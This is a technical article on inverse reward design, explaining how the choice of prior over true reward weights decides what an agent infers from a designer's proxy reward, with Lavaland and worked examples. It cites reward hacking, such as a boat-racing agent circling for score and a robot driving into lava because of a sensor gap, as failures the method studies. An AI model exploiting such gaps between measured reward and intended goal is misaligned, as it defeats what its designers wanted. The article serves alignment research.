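# Choosing a prior over true reward weights when learning from a proxy reward

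## A written reward function as evidence about the intended one

In reinforcement learning, an engineer defines success for a program by writing a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to whatever the program brings about. The program, called the agent, then searches for behaviour that earns a high total. Inverse reward design (IRD) is a method that treats the written function as evidence about what the engineer wanted, and uses it to compute a probability distribution over the reward functions she may have had in mind. This calculation requires a prior, a distribution recording how plausible each candidate was before anyone looked at the evidence. The choice of prior can determine whether a robot drives into a hazard or goes round it.

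A written reward function is evidence to treat with caution because designers get reward functions wrong. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in his doctoral thesis, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, describes a boat-racing video game in which the designers rewarded the score because it was easy to measure. The agent learned to circle in the wrong direction, collecting an item that raised its score without getting closer to winning. Language models now write reward functions too, and they make similar mistakes. Eureka, for instance, uses GPT-4 to generate rewards for control tasks, and *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) describes specific ways in which machine-written rewards go wrong. Often a reward function works well in the situations its author pictured while writing it but fails in one she did not foresee.

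### Trajectories, features and weights

A trajectory is the record of one complete run: where the agent was at each step and what it did there. A feature is a measured property of a trajectory, such as the number of grass cells the robot crossed. Write φ(ξ) for the list of all the feature values of a trajectory ξ, and w for a list of weights, one for each feature. A linear reward multiplies every feature value by its weight and adds up the results:

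r(ξ; w) = w·φ(ξ)

Suppose a robot has to cross a yard to reach a target, and the reward weights are +1 for the target, +0.1 for each cell of dirt and −0.2 for each cell of grass. A detour over eight cells of dirt earns 1 + 0.8 = 1.8. A short cut over two cells of dirt and three of grass earns 1 + 0.2 − 0.6 = 0.6, so the robot takes the detour. The three weights fully describe the designer's preferences, so finding out what she wants means finding out her weights.

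The true reward weights, w*, are the unknown numbers that express how much the designer values each feature. She may never have written them down, and perhaps could not. The proxy reward is the function she did write, with weights w̃. She wrote it with a training environment in mind, but the agent must later act in a new test environment. Formally, an environment here is a Markov decision process without the reward. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, and a limit on the number of steps.

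### From the proxy back to the true reward

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed interpreting the proxy in light of the environment the designer wrote it for. The model's only assumption about the designer is that she is more likely to write a proxy if the behaviour it produces in the training environment scores well under her true reward. She need not have considered any other environment, and she may make mistakes even in the training environment.

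IRD is related to an older method, inverse reinforcement learning. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Hadfield-Menell described planning as going from a reward function to a course of action, and inverse reinforcement learning as going from somebody's observed actions back to the reward function behind them. IRD starts from the reward function the designer wrote, rather than from observations of the designer doing the task, and infers the intended reward function from the behaviour the written one would produce.

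The problem is to infer the true reward function from the proxy the designer chose. The other inputs are a space of possible true reward functions, the training environment M̃, the set of proxies the designer could have written, and a model of how the agent behaves when given any one of them. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors infer the true reward function as follows.

First, let the agent plan in the training environment with the proxy as its reward. They take the agent to be good at this without being perfect: it follows a trajectory ξ with probability proportional to exp(w̃·φ(ξ)), so that trajectories with a high proxy reward are the common ones. Next, average the features over those trajectories. The result, φ̃, is a summary of what the proxy leads to in training, so many cells of dirt, so many of grass, and it is the only thing about the proxy that the rest of the calculation uses.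 Now take any candidate w for the true weights and compute w·φ̃, which is how good that behaviour would be if w were what the designer wanted. The likelihood, the probability that a designer with true weights w* would have written the observed proxy, is then

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β w*·φ̃)

β measures the designer's rationality. At β = 0 she picks proxies at random, so her choice carries no information. As β grows, she more reliably picks the proxies that produce the best behaviour in training.

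Bayes' rule turns the likelihood around. In words: start with how plausible each candidate was beforehand, multiply by how strongly that candidate would have led one to expect the evidence, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. For IRD this gives

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ exp(β w·φ̃) P(w) / Z̃(w)

The left side is the posterior, the distribution over true weights given the proxy. On the right, exp(β w·φ̃) is larger for candidate weights w that make the designer's choice of proxy more sensible. Dividing by Z̃(w), the sum of the same exponential over all the proxies the designer could have written, turns this score into a probability. P(w) is the prior.

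Suppose a designer can choose between two proxies, one that sends the robot on a detour over dirt and one that sends it on a short cut over grass. The agent considers two hypotheses: the detour is worth either one unit more to her than the short cut or one unit less. She writes the detour proxy. With β = 1, a designer who prefers the detour does this with probability e/(e + 1), about 0.73, and one who prefers the short cut does it with probability 0.27. If the two hypotheses were equally plausible beforehand, the posterior probability that she prefers the detour is 73%. If the prior probability was only 10%, the posterior is 23%, so the agent still believes she would probably rather it crossed the grass. With β = 5, the same 10% prior gives a posterior of 94%. Whether the prior or the evidence dominates therefore depends on how reliable the designer is assumed to be.

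IRD differs from standard Bayesian inference by including the training environment, M̃, in its formulas. Suppose a designer gives lava a weight of zero or leaves it out of the reward. If her training environment was full of lava and the robot drove straight through it, this is quite good evidence that she does not mind lava, but if there was no lava, it is evidence of very little. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also models the true reward as random and the proxy as an approximation to it, but assumes that the proxy is independent of the environment given the true reward. IRD needs the proxy to depend on the training environment, because that dependence lets the agent distrust parts of the proxy.

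*Inverse Reward Design* compares inferring the intended reward function from a written one to the way people interpret one another's remarks. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red concludes that some are not, since a speaker who meant all of them would have said "all". Similarly, the agent infers what the designer intended from the proxy she chose and the alternatives she could have chosen.

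### Lavaland

The lava comes from the paper's test case, a grid world called Lavaland. Alice, the designer, programs a robot that moves one cell at a time, north, south, east or west. The terrain is target, dirt, grass or lava. Alice wants the robot to reach the target quickly and avoid grass and lava, but she expects it to meet only target, dirt and grass. She does not think of lava, and no training map contains it. Her proxy reward is the same as in the yard example, with +1 for target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass.

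On a map with lava, one route to the target might cross two cells of dirt and three of lava, and another four of dirt and three of grass. A robot that follows the proxy as written gives lava a weight of zero, so it scores the first route at 1.2 and the second at 0.8, and drives into the lava. If Alice's true weight on lava is −10, the first route is worth −28.8 to her. This is a negative side effect, the first of the two failures that Lavaland models, in which the agent disregards something that matters because the designer left it out.

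An agent that runs IRD does not conclude from the zero in Alice's proxy that the true weight on lava is zero. Any weight on lava, whether −10, 0 or +10, would have led to the same behaviour on a map without lava, so the agent cannot infer the true weight from her choice of proxy.

The second failure is reward hacking, in which the agent exploits a gap between a measurement and the thing it was supposed to measure. Here the robot has two sensors, each with indicators for grass, dirt and target, which makes six features. The sensors always agree in training, but they disagree about lava at test time. In the version in Hadfield-Menell's thesis, the first sensor registers lava as target and the second registers it as grass, and Alice's proxy refers only to the first sensor. A robot that takes the proxy literally therefore heads for the lava as if it were the target. But a proxy that put the same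 weights on the second sensor, or split them between the two, would have produced identical behaviour in training, so the evidence does not favour any of these proxies. In the illustration of this example, the IRD robot goes to the cell on which both sensors agree.

In both cases, the inference only makes the robot uncertain about the true weights. The robot takes a detour because of an added risk-averse planning step, in which it draws several sets of weights from the posterior and picks the plan with the highest worst-case reward across them.

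The 2017 experiment ran four versions of this world. Two gave the robot clean indicators of terrain type, one version for each failure, and used a randomly drawn proxy. In the two harder versions, the robot saw no terrain labels, only a list of 50 numbers for each cell, scattered around a mean that depended on the hidden terrain type. These versions used the values +1, +0.1 and −0.2. In one, the researchers fitted a linear reward to 1,000 sampled cells of familiar terrain. In the other, they trained a classifier to sort cells into dirt, grass and target, and attached the values to its output. Neither the fitted reward nor the classifier included anything that stood for lava. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test map was 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The researchers measured the fraction of runs in which the robot touched lava, and compared a robot that optimised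 the proxy literally with robots that used IRD with risk-averse planning, under two approximations to Z̃.

The IRD robots touched lava less often. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the fractions only in a bar chart, but they say the robots reliably avoided both failures in the simple worlds. The linear fit to raw observations gave similar results. Every method did worse with the classifier. It was trained only on dirt, grass and target, so it must label lava as one of the three, and there is a fair chance that it labels at least one lava cell on a map as "target".

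These results are encouraging evidence for the method as a whole, on toy maps with simulated designers, but weaker evidence for any one part of it. The IRD robot differs from the literal robot in both how it interprets the proxy and how cautiously it plans, and both differences make it more likely to avoid unfamiliar ground. "Inverse Reward Design" includes a preliminary comparison in which the details of the cautious planner mattered a good deal, but it reports no comparison in which the prior changes.

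### The prior in the experiment

The paper assumes a prior distribution over the true reward, and P(w) appears in the posterior, but the text never states which distribution the experiments used. In the two simpler worlds, the proxies w̃ were drawn at random, but this doesn't determine the prior, which is a distribution over the true weights w*.

NIPS (now NeurIPS), the machine-learning conference that accepted *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), published the referees' reports on the paper. The second referee objects that the authors "don't address the prior" and asks what one should do about it, while allowing that there will be no universal answer. The same report quotes a phrase from the submitted draft, "constrained to lie on a hypercube", which is absent from the published version. The phrase may describe a prior that confines the true weights to a box, with every weight between fixed limits,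 but it could as easily have referred to the proxies. The published paper returns to the prior once, in its discussion of limitations, and warns that IRD cannot work well unless the prior gives some probability to a reasonable approximation of the true reward.

Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) state their prior explicitly in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, a follow-up that shares an author with the original IRD paper. They sample weight vectors with entries between −9 and 9 and treat every sampled vector as equally probable. They also state that IRD cannot infer the weight of a feature that is absent from training, such as lava in Lavaland.

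In the 2017 result, the robot avoided lava even though the proxy contained no information about lava. The paper's explanation is that two reward functions which produce similar behaviour in training "should be treated as equally likely", so rewards that penalise lava remain plausible and the cautious planner guards against them. But the likelihood only multiplies both candidates by the same factor, so they end up equally likely only if the prior made them equally likely to begin with. The result therefore probably depended on the choice of prior, which was left unstated. If the prior had put nearly all its probability on lava being as harmless as dirt, the same proxy, formula and planner would probably have sent the robot straight across.

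## What the proxy leaves for the prior to decide

In any IRD problem, some changes in the true weights don't affect the probability of any proxy the designer could have written, and along those changes the posterior has the same shape as the prior. The missing evidence about lava is an extreme case. We can identify these changes with a few lines of algebra.

### Changes in the weights that leave the likelihood alone

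Suppose the designer could have written any of n proxies. Let φ₁ be the average feature counts that the first one produces in training, φ₂ those of the second, and so on up to φₙ. If she wrote proxy j, the likelihood is

P(proxy j | w) = exp(β w·φⱼ) / [exp(β w·φ₁) + … + exp(β w·φₙ)]

The sum in the denominator is Z̃(w). Dividing top and bottom by the numerator gives

P(proxy j | w) = 1 / [exp(β w·(φ₁ − φⱼ)) + … + exp(β w·(φₙ − φⱼ))]

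The feature counts now appear only as differences, so the likelihood depends on w only through the numbers w·(φᵢ − φⱼ). Each number is how much more reward proxy i's training behaviour would earn than proxy j's if w were the true weights.

Suppose a change in the weights, u, is at right angles to all the differences, so that u·(φᵢ − φⱼ) = 0 for every pair of proxies. Then u·φᵢ has the same value, c, for every proxy. Replacing w with w + u multiplies both the numerator and every term of Z̃(w) by exp(βc). These factors cancel, so the likelihood stays the same and u is an uninformed direction. There are no other uninformed directions, because the ratio between the likelihoods of proxies i and j is exp(β w·(φᵢ − φⱼ)). If u is not at right angles to φᵢ − φⱼ, adding it to w changes this ratio and therefore at least one of the two likelihoods.

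Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove that adding the same constant vector to the features of every training trajectory leaves the posterior unchanged, again because only differences matter. This holds too for their second approximation to Z̃(w), which sums over the trajectories the robot could take rather than the proxies the designer could write. The relevant differences are then those between trajectories, which can cover more directions than the differences between proxies do. The approximation may therefore treat the proxy as informative about a direction when the exact formula would not. A terrain that no trajectory can touch affects neither the approximation nor the exact formula.

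The yard from the last section shows how little a single environment can convey. Suppose the map offers only the two routes described there. Their feature counts, in the order target, dirt, grass, lava, are (1, 8, 0, 0) for the detour and (1, 2, 3, 0) for the short cut. Every proxy produces some mixture of the two routes, so the feature counts from any two proxies differ by a multiple of (0, 6, −3, 0). The designer's choice of proxy therefore gives information about only one combination of the four unknown weights, six times the dirt weight minus three times the grass weight. Raising the dirt weight by 1 and the grass weight by 2 leaves the likelihood unchanged.

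The proxy gives no information about the lava weight here because there is no lava. It gives none about the target weight either, because both routes collect the target exactly once. A proxy can give information about a feature's weight only if some proxies produce more of that feature than others. If the robot could also stay where it was, and some proxy made it do so, the target count would vary and the target weight would enter the likelihood.

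### Splitting the weights in two

One can write any list of weights as w = a + b, where a is a combination of the differences φᵢ − φⱼ and b is at right angles to all of them. Call a the informed part and b the uninformed part. The likelihood depends only on a, so write it L(a). Bayes' rule then gives

P(a, b | proxy) ∝ L(a) P(a) P(b | a)

Summing over all values of b removes the last factor, because P(b | a) sums to one:

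P(a | proxy) ∝ L(a) P(a)

Dividing the first line by the second leaves

P(b | a, proxy) = P(b | a)

Given the informed part, the posterior of the uninformed part equals its prior. To find the overall distribution of b, average this conditional prior over whatever the agent now believes about a:

P(b | proxy) = ∫ P(b | a) P(a | proxy) da

If the prior makes a and b independent, the integral equals P(b), and the agent learns nothing about b from the proxy. If the prior makes them dependent, the agent's beliefs about b can change, but they change because its beliefs about a changed, and the prior already fixed how b depends on a.

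The split depends on the features' units, because changing from cells to metres does not preserve right angles. The reward differences between training behaviours, w·(φᵢ − φⱼ), stay the same, so it is safer to think of the informed part as a set of these differences than as a particular list of weights.

### Lava, and two sensors that always agree

In Lavaland's first failure, the lava count in training is zero under every proxy, so the lava weight never enters L. If the prior makes the lava weight independent of the other weights, its posterior is the same as its prior. The prior of Mindermann and colleagues spreads each weight evenly between −9 and 9. Under it, the probability that a cell of lava is worth less than −1 to Alice is 8/18, or 44%, both before she writes a proxy and after, whichever one she writes.

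The grass indicators of the two sensors, with weights w₁ and w₂, illustrate the second failure. In training, any proxy produces the same number of grass cells on both sensors, so every difference has equal entries for the two indicators. Raising w₁ by one and lowering w₂ by one is a change at right angles to all of these differences, so the likelihood depends on the two weights only through their sum, w₁ + w₂. If Alice's proxy puts −0.2 on the first sensor and nothing on the second, then (−0.2, 0), (0, −0.2), (−0.1, −0.1) and even (5, −5.2) all have the same likelihood.

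The consequences at test time are easy to compute. Recall that the first sensor registers lava as target and the second registers it as grass. The reward of a lava cell is then the first sensor's target weight plus the second sensor's grass weight. Suppose, generously, that the proxy revealed both sums exactly, 1 for target and −0.2 for grass. Write d for the first sensor's weight minus the second's, once for each terrain. The reward of a lava cell comes to

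0.4 + (d_target − d_grass)/2

If all the weight is on the first sensor, as in the proxy, the cell is worth 1, the same as the target. If all the weight is on the second sensor, the cell is worth −0.2, the same as grass. If the weight is split evenly, the cell is worth 0.4. The 0.4 comes from the evidence, and everything else comes from the prior. Gaussian, sparse and proxy-centred priors divide the weight quite differently.

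Even if two weights are independent, their sum and difference may not be. If w₁ and w₂ each lie between −9 and 9, the sizes of their sum and difference cannot add up to more than 18. A sum of −0.2 still allows a difference of up to 17.8 in size, but a sum of 16 restricts the difference to between −2 and 2. Because the prior limits the range of each weight, an agent that learned the sum was 16 would become much surer of the difference, even though the likelihood does not depend on the difference.

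### When the prior ties lava to grass

A designer who dislikes one kind of rough ground may well dislike another, and a prior can express this as a correlation. Suppose the prior for the grass weight G and the lava weight L is Gaussian, the bell-shaped distribution that a mean and a variance fully describe. Both weights have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.5. One can then write

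L = 0.5 G + e

where e has mean 0 and variance 0.75 and is independent of G. Training contains grass but no lava. Suppose that the proxy moves the agent's belief about grass to mean −1 and variance 0.25. The equation linking L to G comes from the prior and the proxy cannot alter it, so the new mean for lava is 0.5 × (−1) = −0.5. The new variance is 0.5² × 0.25 + 0.75 = 0.8125.

The agent has now come to expect that Alice dislikes lava, on the strength of a proxy written for a yard without any. If the posterior for grass is also Gaussian, the probability that the lava weight is negative has risen from 50% to 71%. All of this movement passes through the correlation. Here is what the same evidence about grass does under other correlations:

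| Prior correlation of grass and lava | Mean lava weight after the proxy | Variance | Probability that lava is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8125 | 29% |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.8125 | 71% |
| 0.9 | −0.9 | 0.3925 | 92% |

In the first row, the same evidence makes lava look attractive. The agent could not determine from the proxy or the training environment which row it should be in.

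### More rationality, and more of the same proxy

A more reliable designer, meaning a larger β, would not make the likelihood depend on b. β only multiplies the differences w·(φᵢ − φⱼ), so a change in w that leaves every difference the same also leaves the likelihood the same, whether β is 1 or 1,000. Repeating the proxy does not help either. If Alice wrote the same proxy ten times for the same environment, choosing independently each time, the likelihood would be L(a)¹⁰, which still does not contain b.

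Under Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' trajectory-based approximation, the agent behaves as if it had watched β demonstrations, each with the average feature counts that the proxy produces in training. Raising β from 1 to 100 adds 99 imaginary demonstrations, but none of them involve lava, because there was none in the yard.

With a correlated prior, a higher β can have an indirect effect, but the effect soon reaches a limit. In the grass and lava example, suppose β is high enough and the evidence good enough for the agent to learn that the grass weight is exactly −1. The variance of the lava weight then falls from 0.8125 to 0.75, and a higher β cannot reduce it further. The probability that lava is bad rises from 71% to 72%.

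### Informed directions still leave a range

When the designer is near-optimal, the evidence often does not determine even the part of the true reward weights that it informs, because her choice of proxy shows which behaviour is best but not by how much.

Mindermann and colleagues illustrate this with Alice, who would pay five dollars to avoid a stop and adjusts her proxy until the program buys the nonstop flight. In a simplified version with two flights, one costs six dollars and has a stop, the other costs seven and is nonstop, and the weight on price is fixed at −1 per dollar. A perfectly rational Alice writes a proxy that picks the nonstop flight if avoiding a stop is worth more than one dollar to her, whether it is worth two dollars or fifty. Her proxy shows that she dislikes stops, but the likelihood is 1 everywhere above one dollar and 0 below it, so the posterior is just the prior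 with everything below one dollar cut off.

The posterior still depends heavily on the prior's shape. If the prior on the cost of a stop is uniform between zero and nine dollars, the posterior is uniform between one and nine, with a mean of five. If the prior is instead exponential with a mean of one dollar, the posterior mean is two dollars. An agent that goes by the posterior mean would pay three dollars more for a nonstop flight under the first prior but not under the second.

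A designer who makes mistakes could in principle reveal more than one who almost never does. With β = 0.5, an Alice whose true cost is five dollars picks the nonstop flight 88% of the time, and one whose true cost is two dollars picks it 62% of the time. If she made the choice repeatedly and independently, how often she slipped would reveal her true cost. With β = 20, both versions of Alice would pick the nonstop flight almost every time. Real designers usually provide only one proxy, so this source of information is mostly hypothetical.

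The simulations in *Active Inverse Reward Design* support the point about ranges. The flight-shopping task has 100 flights with 20 randomly drawn features each, so no direction in the weights should be entirely uninformed. But an agent that ran full IRD 20 times, with the simulated designer choosing from the whole set of proxies each time, remained too uncertain to do well in new environments. Small random sets of proxies did better after as few as five questions, because they made the designer choose between suboptimal behaviours. A perfectly rational designer facing the full set can only identify its best member, whereas pairwise comparisons can recover a complete ranking. The simulated designer followed the same likelihood that the agent assumed, so the remaining uncertainty did not come from a wrong model of her.

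The curvature of the log-likelihood measures both the complete lack of information in uninformed directions and the flatness in informed ones. Along a direction u, it equals β² times the variance of u·φᵢ across the proxies, with each proxy weighted by its probability given w. In an uninformed direction, u·φᵢ is the same for every proxy, so the variance is zero. When the designer is nearly perfect, almost all the probability is on one proxy, so the variance is close to zero in every direction unless two proxies are nearly tied.

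Recent work on inverse reinforcement learning uses the same quantity, the curvature of the optimal value. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) use it to measure how much an expert's demonstrations in a given environment reveal about the reward. Where the curvature is zero, no number of demonstrations in that environment helps, though a suitably different environment may. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise characterizes the unidentifiable directions of a linear reward as those in which this curvature is zero.

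Villin and colleagues trace the flat directions to two sources. One is reward at states the expert cannot reach, which is Alice's situation with lava. The other is potential shaping, a way of adding reward for progress that cancels out over a whole trajectory. Suppose one of the robot's features measures how much closer it has moved to the target. Every route from the gate to the target closes the same total distance, however winding it is. If all the training behaviours follow such routes, they give no information about the weight on progress, even though the feature is present on every map and the robot generates plenty of data about it.

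### Partial identification

Statisticians and econometricians have long worked with partially identified models, in which even unlimited data would narrow an unknown quantity only to a set of values, called the identification region. For IRD with a yard without lava, the identification region for the lava weight is every value that the prior allows.

Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, observes that Bayesian analysis of a nonidentified model is always possible given a proper prior, one whose probabilities sum to one. But there is "no Bayesian free lunch", because some quantities have exactly the same distribution before and after the data, and finding them can take some effort. In the grass and lava example, this quantity is e, the lava weight minus half the grass weight, which has mean 0 and variance 0.75 throughout. The data do change the distribution of the lava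 weight itself, moving its mean from 0 to −0.5.

Poirier also warns about improper priors, which spread probability evenly over an infinite range and so do not sum to one. The data often fix this in ordinary problems, but they cannot for lava. An engineer who tried to stay neutral by making every lava weight from minus to plus infinity equally plausible would get the same unusable distribution back, and a robot could not draw samples from it. She has to choose limits, or a rate at which extreme weights become less plausible.

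Gustafson (2011), in *Bayesian Inference in Partially Identified Models*, explains that with unlimited data the posterior concentrates on the true value of the part that the data identify, and the rest follows the conditional prior given that value, as derived above. He adds that the prior does not always fix the weights inside the identification region in advance, because different data can lead to the same region with different weights. In the correlated example, every lava weight remains possible whatever the agent learns about grass, but what it learns changes their probabilities.

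Gustafson measured how much this shifting helps in two medical examples. One is a trial in which some patients never take the treatment, whichever group they are in. Nobody can observe how these patients would have fared with it, just as Alice's robot cannot observe its designer's reaction to lava. He drew the truth many times from the prior and checked how much probability density each method put on it. A posterior that used the data only to locate the region typically put about 15% more density on the truth than the original prior truncated to the region. Using the rest of the information in the data added about 2.4%. In the second example, on genes and environmental exposure, that further gain was negligible. The prior was correct by construction in these draws, so the figures are of limited use to an engineer who is unsure whether her own prior is correct.

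A wrong prior can produce unwarranted confidence. *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models* (Moon and Schorfheide, 2012) shows that in large samples, Bayesian credible sets, ranges that hold most of the posterior probability, leave out parts of the identified set estimated from the data, even though the data provide no evidence against those parts. In the correlated example, the central 90% of the posterior for lava runs from about −2.0 to 1.0. Alice's true weight in the last section was −10, which the agent would regard as practically impossible because of the prior alone.

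One response is to do without a prior where the data are uninformative. Kline and Tamer (2016), in *Bayesian inference in a class of partially identified models*, map beliefs about the identified quantities into statements about the identification region, without placing any prior on the unidentified quantity. Applied to IRD, this would give a posterior for the informed reward differences and, for lava, the statement that any weight is possible. That statement claims no more than the data support, but it is hard for a robot to act on. Without limits on the lava weight, the worst case of any route that touches lava is infinitely bad and the best case is infinitely good. An engineer who then imposes limits makes an assumption that the proxy does not support, much as she would by choosing a prior.

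The split can also help with computation. Lee and Gustafson (2024) report in *Issues of parameterization and computation for posterior inference in partially identified models* that standard sampling algorithms can perform poorly on partially identified models, and that changing the parameterization can help. In IRD, one could run the sampler on the informed part alone, then draw the uninformed part directly from its conditional prior. The sampler would then not have to explore directions in which the likelihood is flat.

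In practice, a direction can fall between informed and uninformed. *How to think about "identifiability" in Bayesian inference?* (2014), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, suggests treating identification as a matter of degree, according to how far the posterior lies from the prior. The harder Lavaland worlds are probably an example. Each cell in them was a list of 50 noisy numbers, so average feature counts would have varied slightly even in directions that separate lava from dirt. Some directions that were strictly uninformed in the simple worlds may have been weakly informed in these, though the prior would still have dominated.

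### When the ambiguity matters

Some gaps in the evidence are harmless, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a way to identify them. Two reward functions belong to the same group if a given source of data would produce identical data for both, so no amount of data from that source can tell them apart. This ambiguity is harmless for a particular use, such as finding the best plan in some environment, if all the reward functions within each group lead to the same result.

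Their paper is mainly about demonstrations and comparisons of trajectories, but the test also applies to proxies. On a map without lava, two rewards that differ only in their lava weight lead to the same plan, so the agent can ignore the prior on lava. On the lava map from the last section, one route crossed two cells of dirt and three of lava, and the other crossed four of dirt and three of grass. Suppose again that the agent knew the dirt and grass weights to be 0.1 and −0.2. The lava route then beats the grass route by 0.4 plus three times the lava weight, so the two break even at a lava weight of about −0.13. The proxy supplies this threshold, and the prior determines how likely the true weight is to fall on either side.

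The part of the prior that the evidence doesn't inform matters whenever two plans in the test environment differ in a way that is not a combination of the training differences. This can happen even without new terrain. In the two-route yard, the evidence concerned only six times the dirt weight minus three times the grass weight. If two routes on a test map are identical except for one extra cell of dirt, the choice between them depends on the sign of the dirt weight alone, which the evidence from the yard did not determine.

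Skalse (2025) proves in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that no rule for choosing among the surviving rewards can guarantee the right plan when the ambiguity matters. Suppose two true rewards would produce the same data. A fixed rule depends only on the data, so it picks the same reward and leads to the same plan in both cases. If that plan is right for both, the two true rewards agreed on the plan. The rule therefore succeeds for every possible true reward only if the ambiguity was already harmless. Taking the posterior average under some prior is one such rule. If every lava weight from −9 to 9 is compatible with the evidence, the safest single guess is 0, and it can still be wrong by 9.

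This is a worst-case result, and a defender of priors can reasonably reply that a prior is only meant to do well on average, weighted towards the cases it assigns high probability. Skalse's thesis allows for this reply. Suppose some set of rewards, perhaps the simple ones or those with few non-zero weights, contains the true reward with probability 95%. Suppose also that the algorithm chooses from that set whenever it can, and that the ambiguity within the set is harmless. The inferred reward is then good enough with probability at least 95%. Such a restriction can remove ambiguity that the evidence leaves, provided that the 95% is accurate. However, further proxies for the same training environment cannot be used to check that number in the uninformed directions.

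## Assumptions about the designer that act like a prior

Besides the prior P(w), setting up IRD requires choosing β and the list of proxies that the designer could have written, which enters the likelihood through Z̃(w). Both choices affect the informed part of the weights, and changing either can have the same effect on the posterior as changing the prior.

### Large weights and careful designers

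β and w enter the likelihood only through their product. Doubling β and halving every true weight leaves each exponent β w·φᵢ as it was, so every proxy keeps its likelihood. Mindermann and colleagues assumed true weights between −9 and 9 and a β of 0.5. They would have got identical likelihoods from weights between −4.5 and 4.5 with β = 1, provided they left the proxies alone. (The agent plans with the proxy's weights, so halving those would make its behaviour more random.) The exchange doesn't affect the agent's plans either, because halving all the rewards leaves the best plan where it was.

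An engineer who widens the prior to express more uncertainty about the weights, without lowering β, also assumes that the designer makes fewer mistakes. Suppose two proxies lead to training behaviours that differ by one unit of a single feature, and β is 0.5. If the prior on that feature's weight is uniform between −9 and 9, the designer picks the better proxy 85% of the time, averaged over the prior. She picks it 56% of the time if the limits are ±0.9, and 98% of the time if they are ±90. These percentages are also how confident the agent is, after seeing her choice, about whether she likes or dislikes the feature.

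For the same reason, β is hard to interpret on its own. Each flight in the shopping task of Mindermann and colleagues has 20 features, and with weights of up to 9 in size, the rewards of two random flights usually differ by tens of units. A designer with β as low as 0.5 would still pick the better of two such flights about 97% of the time. The length of a run matters too. In the yard, Alice's proxy weights make the detour worth 1.2 more than the short cut. If those were also her true weights and β were 1, she would choose a detour proxy over a short-cut proxy 77% of the time. If every distance in the yard were doubled, she would do so 92% of the time.

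Once the units of reward are fixed, β and the scale of the weights are no longer interchangeable. In the example with two flights, the weight on price was −1 per dollar, so β described how often Alice would make a mistake that cost her a dollar. If the units aren't fixed, an engineer who is unsure of β can give it its own prior, but the proxy still provides information only about the product βw. The priors on β and w then act as a single prior over that product.

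The proxy alone doesn't even determine the sign of the weights, because multiplying both β and w by −1 leaves their product unchanged. A designer who loves grass but reliably writes the worst available proxy therefore looks the same as one who hates grass and reliably writes the best, and only the assumption that β is positive rules out the first. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites Armstrong and Mindermann's broader 2018 proof that one cannot in general infer both a person's reward function and how she acts on it from the same behaviour. A method has to assume how reward and behaviour are linked or learn it from other data.

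With enough evidence, a wrong value of β can be harmless. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, consider an algorithm that is given a demonstrator's complete policy and assumes noisy rationality. They report that it infers a reward that ranks all policies correctly even if it assumes the wrong β, because the error only rescales the reward.

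This needs a prior that has room for the rescaled reward. Villin and colleagues state that the true weights, multiplied by the ratio of the real β to the assumed one, must stay within the assumed limit on their size. Suppose Alice's true weights on two features are 8 and 2, her real β is 1, the agent assumes 0.5, and there is plenty of evidence about each weight separately. The agent would need weights of 16 and 4 to fit her choices. If the prior limits weights to ±9, the agent can only infer 9 and 4, so a preference of four to one shrinks to a little over two to one. With a single proxy, evidence is limited, so a wrong β can reverse the conclusion, as the detour example in the first section showed.

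### The proxies she might have written

Z̃(w) adds up a term for every proxy on the designer's list, so the agent's conclusions depend on what it thinks she turned down. Two behaviours are enough to see how. Let a share m of the possible proxies make the agent do A in training, and the remaining 1 − m make it do B. Write d for the advantage of A over B in true reward. Dividing the top and bottom of the likelihood by the exponential for B, and dropping the total number of proxies, which is the same for every w, gives the relative likelihood of a proxy that produces A:

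exp(βd) / (m exp(βd) + 1 − m)

If the designer is indifferent, d is 0 and the expression equals 1. As d grows, the 1 − m in the denominator becomes negligible, the exponentials cancel, and the expression approaches 1/m. With β = 1 it takes these values:

| Advantage of A, d | m = 0.05 | m = 0.5 | m = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.007 | 0.013 | 0.12 |
| −2 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
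| 2 | 5.6 | 1.8 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 17.7 | 2.0 | 1.05 |
| Limit as d grows | 20 | 2 | 1.05 |

If only one proxy in twenty produces A, a designer's choice of such a proxy can favour a strong preference for A over indifference by up to 20 to 1. If nineteen in twenty produce A, the ratio cannot exceed about 1.05 to 1, however careful the designer is, because someone who picked a proxy blindly would nearly always have got A too. Evidence against a strong preference for the alternative has no such limit. As d becomes more negative, the likelihood falls towards zero for every m below 1, so even a very common behaviour can be strong evidence against that preference.

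The share m depends on which proxies the engineer considers possible. In the two-route yard, an agent that plans perfectly takes the detour whenever twice the proxy's dirt weight exceeds its grass weight. If both weights can be anywhere from −1 to 1, this holds for half of all proxies, and the evidence for a strong preference over indifference is at most 2 to 1. An engineer might reasonably think that nobody would penalise dirt. Excluding proxies that do so raises m to 7/8 and lowers the limit to 1.14 to 1. If she also excludes proxies that reward grass, every remaining proxy produces the detour, and Alice's choice gives no information about which route she prefers. The agent can then use the engineer's knowledge that people dislike grass only if she includes it in P(w).

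Rearranging the posterior makes the connection with the prior exact:

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ exp(β w·φ̃) × [P(w) / Z̃(w)]

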